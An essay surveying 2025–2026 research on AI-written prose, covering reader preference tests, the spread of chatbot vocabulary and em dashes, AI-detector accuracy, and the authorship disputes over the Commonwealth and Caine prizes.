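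Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran an experiment that also tests Read's prediction. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated the same authors from the same prompts. Each prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the passage to write. The prompt for Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, described a narrator who records the news on September 11 and keeps watching a woman leap from the North Tower. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

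The researchers then trained separate versions of GPT-4o further, each on the complete works of one of 30 of the authors. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage as the better written. The figures for prompting alone are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | Prompt only | After training on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
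| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

The trained version did even better on closeness to the author's style: writers chose it 74 percent of the time and general readers 80 percent. The published odds ratios, such as 5.42 for general readers on quality, make the preference look stronger than the percentages do, because they divide the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the person's, which squares the odds. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on the same experiment but lets the majority of three judges decide each pair, which also widens the gaps. By that count, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs before the extra training and the machine's in 62 percent after it.

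The extra training gave GPT-4o more text but no experience. Afterward, trained writers went from disliking its prose to slightly preferring it, and the training also made the passages less clichéd. Read would predict this result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad imagery comes from having no body.

One of the machine passages imitates Marilynne Robinson on wanting a berry, whose taste "is gifted to it as much by memory as by its savor". An expert judge praised the rhythm of a sentence in which, at dusk, "the side of the house was cooling", and later there are "rare flowers with leaves like hands". So a model wrote persuasively about taste and touch. But the human imitation also has the berry, because both passages followed a summary of something Robinson had written. The model found words for ideas that a person had supplied. The experiment weakens the claim of impossibility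 but doesn't refute it, because it didn't test whether the model could think of a comparison as good as Woolf's on its own. Woolf was one of the 50 authors imitated, but the models imitated her from a prompt alone because the extra training covered only living authors.

The human competition was also weaker than some accounts imply. The judges compared AI imitations of writers such as Junot Díaz with imitations by graduate students, who earned $75 for each passage and were not writing in their own voices. The researchers left out the original passages because judges might have recognised them. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* wrongly describes the judges as preferring the AI imitations "to the writers themselves".

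Dong and Yakura (2026) came closer to Kriss's subject in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, because their 644 writers had to invent comparisons for their own experiences. Each completed the sentence "It feels like ..." about the most disgusting thing they had ever eaten or drunk, the messiest room they had lived in, a boring class and a terrible film or show. Some wrote alone, and others first saw five metaphors suggested by GPT-4o. Another 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing that AI was involved.

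GPT-4o has never eaten anything, but its suggestions helped people write better metaphors about food. Scores for aptness and clear explanation rose by 3.1 points among native English speakers and 3.7 among others. Scores for novelty and surprise rose by 4.8 points among native speakers and hardly at all among the rest. Dong and Yakura conclude that the best metaphors gained little or nothing. That is true of the non-native speakers' novelty scores, but among native speakers, novelty rose by 4.5 points near the top of the range and 7.5 near the bottom. However, the writers could change or ignore the suggestions, so people who remembered the food were deciding which comparison fitted it.

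The researchers also had three models answer as each writer, using details such as age, education and native language. They represented each metaphor's meaning numerically and measured variety by its distance from the average of the others on the same topic. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 percent of the variety of people writing alone. Adding randomness helped only up to a point, and the one setting that went further produced gibberish for about one word in seven. Kriss could explain the gap by saying that each of the 644 people remembers a different messy room. Preference training might also have narrowed the models' range, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Nobody rated these metaphors, so the result doesn't show whether any of them was good.

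In March 2026, the New York Times ran a public version of the test, asking readers to choose between AI and human passages in five pairs. Its introduction, quoted in Tures's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, mentions sceptics who think AI can't be truly creative because it lacks "worldly experiences". More than 86,000 people took part, and 54 percent preferred the AI, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. With only five pairs, a different choice of passages could easily have reversed such a small lead. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) quotes the newspaper's explanation that AI chose an existing piece of strong writing and then wrote its own version, so here too a person had supplied the idea.

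Readers who examined the passages closely disagreed about the imagery. In the discussion under *hot take problems with ai prose*, one reader objected that Claude's "A fever brought down will rise again somewhere" doesn't illustrate its intended point. Another preferred Claude's passage about a church roof that nobody repairs to Cormac McCarthy's passage on war, because Claude's called up a definite scene.

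Read objects to such tests more generally in Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, arguing that people want to prefer human writing, so they first guess which passage is human and then prefer it. He cites an experiment in which people sorting poems into human and machine were right only 46.6 percent of the time, worse than guessing, apparently because they took simple poems for human and difficult ones for incoherent machine output. If he is right, a blind preference partly reflects what readers believe about AI.

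*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026) fits that suspicion. Fifteen avid readers compared human and machine translations of excerpts from recent novels, each about 8,000 words long. They couldn't reliably tell which translation was human, guessing correctly 17 times out of 30, and they tended to prefer the one they believed was human. When they compared shorter chunks, they preferred the actual human translation 522 times out of 772. Both translations took their images from the same novelist, so the machine's lower score probably has little to do with an inability to invent images.

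### The same words from a person

A blind test can't show whether a writer's experience makes an image worth more. If a model and a novelist wrote the same sentence, readers who didn't know who wrote which would have no reason to prefer either, but Kriss could still say that the model's was worth less.

Tests that label texts as human or AI address the question more directly, but their results conflict. According to Read, people consistently prefer whatever carries a human label, even when a machine wrote it. In *Know Your Author* (2026), labels made no reliable difference to ratings of short stories. Stories averaged 4.72 when labelled human, 4.52 when labelled AI and 4.37 with no label. A modest penalty for AI could have gone undetected, but these readers showed no strong objection to stories attributed to a machine without experience.

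Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their writers after telling them that judges, often the writers themselves, had preferred machine passages. Several now said the value of writing lies in the process. One called it "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", and another said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work". Anyone who thinks experience matters in itself should change their mind about a passage on learning that there was none behind it, so the writers could consistently think less of passages they had praised before they knew the source. Readers of a memoir feel cheated when they learn that the author invented it, although the words stay the same. A single image in a novel is a harder case, since few readers of *To the Lighthouse* care whether Woolf had ever looked at the sea and thought of dinner.

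## How the style spreads and how readers respond

Kriss also thinks that people are picking up chatbots' phrasing, and that readers resent prose they believe a machine wrote. The first claim is hard to test in writing, because a word someone picked up from a chatbot looks the same as one pasted from its output, as with the "delves" in PubMed.

### Em dashes in preprints and press releases

*em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) counts em dashes in 69,632 preprints from 2020 to 2025 on medRxiv, a site where medical researchers post papers before peer review. Czuma used medRxiv because it keeps the original dashes, while PubMed's records convert nearly all of them to plainer punctuation. Before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, 4.2 percent of the preprints' Discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, contained at least one em dash. Afterwards 11.6 percent did, and the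 number of em dashes per Discussion, adjusted for length, rose 3.3-fold.

The share stayed near 4 percent through 2023, then reached 8.0 percent in 2024 and 20.3 percent in 2025. Czuma thinks the rise came late because people adopted the new tools gradually. Changes in the models probably contributed too, since the dash-prone GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 for free users in May 2024. Czuma registered the plan in advance, with two checks that could have overturned the result. The first split the preprints from before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date and showed no rise. The second showed almost no rise in acknowledgments and data-availability statements, which few authors would ask a chatbot to polish.

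Czuma's second study, *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (2026), covers 146,239 press releases that 480 congressional offices issued from 2021 to 2025. It counts only dashes with no space on either side, which are unusual in American press writing. Their density stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters for four years, then jumped to 0.22 in 2025. The share of releases with at least one rose from about 13 percent to nearly 25 percent. Density also almost doubled in the 224 offices that issued releases every year, so the new members who arrived after the 2024 election don't account for all of the increase. Those 224 offices may have hired new staff, however.

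Czuma calls the congressional result exploratory because one planned check failed. Press releases open with a place name and a dash, which the software had to remove before counting. A dash remained near the start of about 5 percent of releases, more than the 2 percent the plan allowed. The failure probably matters little, since ignoring the first 200 characters of every release barely changed the result.

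Neither study can distinguish a model's em dashes from those of a person who has picked up the habit. If 16 more Discussions in every 100 contain an em dash, those 16 authors may have used a chatbot, or they may have come to like em dashes. Some details suggest chatbots. Most keyboards have no em dash key, so typing one takes a little effort, and an author who had come to like them would probably use a few in the acknowledgments too, although acknowledgments are so short and formulaic that this is only a hint. Single words are easier to pick up. As *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) points out, once a chatbot's vocabulary has entered speech, an author can use it without copying anything from a model.

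### Unscripted speech

Podcasts are a better place to look for imitation because people can't paste a chatbot's words into spontaneous conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) covers 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with about half the words from before 2022 and half from after it. Of 34 words that chatbots are known for, 20 appeared in the podcasts, and their use rose by about 23 percent on average. The use of synonyms such as "explore" and "examine" hardly changed.

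The counts behind that average are small. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which is only about 31 uses before and 50 after, and chance could explain the difference. "Crucial" and "realm", two other words that chatbots often use, became less common. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about a fifth of the earlier words and nearly a third of the later ones, so some of the change may reflect a different mix of speakers.

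*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, reached a similar result. The researchers have since extended their collection to April 2026. They trained software to recognise unscripted talk by its sound and kept 824,634 podcast episodes, or 737,083 hours. They estimated how common each word would have become without ChatGPT by combining other words whose popularity had followed the same path before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than estimated, with a margin of error from 22 to 63 percent. It did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common.

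Podcasters could still have picked up these words from one another, or from articles that ChatGPT had helped to write. To test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change people's word choice, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly set to use only one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People copy human partners about as readily, but a very large number of people talk to the same few chatbots. Because the test came minutes after the game, it cannot show how long the effect lasts.

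The use of "delve" in the podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the estimate, by 15 percent in science and technology and by 35 percent in a general sample. The use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" because people associated it with chatbots, while OpenAI's newer models also used it less.

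Kriss is right that people pick up some of the machines' words, at least for a while. Both podcast studies counted single words, but phrasing annoys him most. Nobody has yet shown that people say "it's not X, it's Y" more often than they used to.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, won the Caribbean round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove". The literary magazine Granta published the story. Within days Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI, posted that it looked like "a 100% AI generated story", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

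Readers thought they recognised the style. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) gave the humming as its first example. The grove "still hums at noon" in the story's opening sentence, and the hum returns in the last. Others pointed to the dashes and to descriptions of the form "not this, but that". The novelist Marlon James set aside the question of AI and mocked the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Pangram, an AI detector, rated the story as at least partly AI-generated.

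The dashes are poor evidence. Global Voices counted about 28 in 3,385 words, or 8.3 per 1,000, which is well above the average for Freeburg's human essays but within their range. The critic Lina Abushouk, whom Global Voices quotes, argues that the formula for "authentic" postcolonial fiction is now so fixed that a model can reproduce it convincingly. If so, a person who had absorbed the same formula would sound like the model, and the other clues may be unreliable too.

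Nazir says he wrote the story himself, and that it grew out of walking to school past rum shops as a child. Health problems keep him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictated to his phone and refined each line before moving to the next. He went through six or seven drafts, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on the writers' assurances. It refused to put unpublished stories through a detector, citing consent and ownership. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that it had to operate "on the principle of trust". In a month-long review, the foundation then questioned the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth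 Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Eight days later Nazir won the overall prize, from 7,806 entries. Granta stopped publishing the prize's winners. The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that the foundation stands by its review but has put off opening the next competition until January 2027 while it revises the rules.

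### How far to trust readers and detectors

Most people are bad at recognising machine prose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Practice helps a good deal. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), frequent users identified machine-written articles very reliably, whereas non-experts identified only 62.5 percent of machine-written short stories. Mollick's hunch therefore deserves more weight than an average reader's, though it is not proof.

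Detectors got their bad reputation from early versions. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61 percent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as A.I.-written. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) cites the same kind of bias as an argument against the verdict on Nazir.

Pangram does far better than those detectors did. The research group Epoch AI tested the version available in June 2026 on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT, including 165 of fiction, and it flagged none. It missed one of 99 fiction passages in which a model had imitated a particular author. Originality.ai, a rival detector, wrongly flagged 10 percent of the human fiction. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested a later version of Pangram on 9,687 human texts, and it flagged none. One of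 the researchers works for Pangram.

Even with a low error rate, the chance that a flagged story involves AI depends on how many writers use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prizewinner in 20 does and that Pangram catches 90 percent of them. Zero errors in 165 fiction passages is compatible with a true error rate as high as 1.8 percent, and at that rate about 72 percent of flagged stories would involve AI. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) gives Pangram an error rate of 0.04 percent, which would raise the figure to 99 percent. Epoch AI drew its human passages from well-known writers, so neither rate necessarily applies to a story set in rural Trinidad and dictated to a phone.

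The prize's earlier winners are a better comparison. Someone ran all the winning stories since 2012 through Pangram, and it flagged one from 2025 and three from 2026, according to Leslie (2026). At five winners a year, it flagged none of the roughly 65 stories from before 2025, which were by writers from the same regions. This counts against the theory that Pangram mistakes the prize's usual style for a machine's. However, most of those stories had been online for years, and Pangram may have been trained on them as examples of human writing.

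It is also hard to tell from a flag what the model did. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged between 64 and 80 percent of human-written scientific abstracts after a model had only lightly edited them. The verdict on "The Serpent in the Grove" is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model had some part in the wording, but weak evidence that one invented the story. The foundation found that AI played no part in the writing, which contradicts even the weaker claim that a model helped with the wording. Its finding rests on interviews and drafts that outsiders cannot assess, because the public statement lists the documents without describing them. Without an agreed answer, nobody can say whether the readers who recognised the style were right.

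Granta had meanwhile asked the chatbot Claude, which answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Many people ridiculed the magazine for this. Desai and colleagues say Granta was "just a few months early", since the best models of late 2026 match Pangram at spotting machine prose. But that doesn't show that Claude's answer in May was reliable. In their tests, GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, judged prose correctly only 75 percent of the time.

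A similar dispute arose over a second prize in October. Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe had won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reported that Pangram rated all of it AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and called the technology biased against African writers. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) reported that the organisers' review found "no evidence" of AI use and that they confirmed the award.

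### Anger and disclosure

Kriss returned to the subject in 2026 with an angrier essay, whose title begins "If you let AI do your writing" and ends with a death threat. This account relies on a reply by Professor Synapse, who does not take the threat literally. Kriss begins with his search for a caterer, in which he found AI drivel on every website. He then turns to writers who win awards with text he considers obviously AI-generated, and to critics who use AI to explain why the work deserved to win. He says people who write this way have become meat puppets for a demon in the cloud, and have persuaded themselves that the ideas and the prose are still theirs.

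Professor Synapse writes nearly everything with AI and tells subscribers to assume so, but wrote a reply to Kriss's essay without it, partly to see whether that was still possible. The reply largely accepts Kriss's complaint but disputes the remedy. Professor Synapse argues that the harm comes from concealment, and that people who regularly use AI should say so and publish a policy so that readers like Kriss can avoid their work. Professor Synapse expects shaming to fail because it pleases people who already hate AI and makes its users more stubborn. Professor Synapse admits to being one of those stubborn users, and to wondering who really wrote the stories.

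Disclosing AI use tends to make readers think less of the writer, which the reply mentions only as a possible fear of backlash. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) reports a study in which 261 people judged the writers of six kinds of text after learning how much AI had contributed. They generally rated the writers as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, and ratings dropped most for personal and social messages. The drop was smaller among participants who knew more about AI. These results support Kriss's claim about resentment, and they also give writers a good reason not to disclose their use of AI.

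The history of "delve" suggests that ridicule has some effect. Speakers dropped the word after it became notorious, and *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites similar declines in scientific writing, although the use of "significant" kept rising. But em dashes kept spreading through medRxiv in 2025, even though people were already joking about them, and 20.9 percent of Discussion sections still had one in the first four months of 2026. Mockery may teach people to remove the best-known signs of A.I. writing without persuading them to write for themselves.

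Newer models still have recognisable habits. Desai and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identify which company's model had written each of a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. It was right for 98 percent of those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Newer models also still use "It's not X, it's Y", even outside English. *Not X, but When* (2026) found the Mandarin equivalent recurring across models, which often used it to make corrections that the context gave no reason for.
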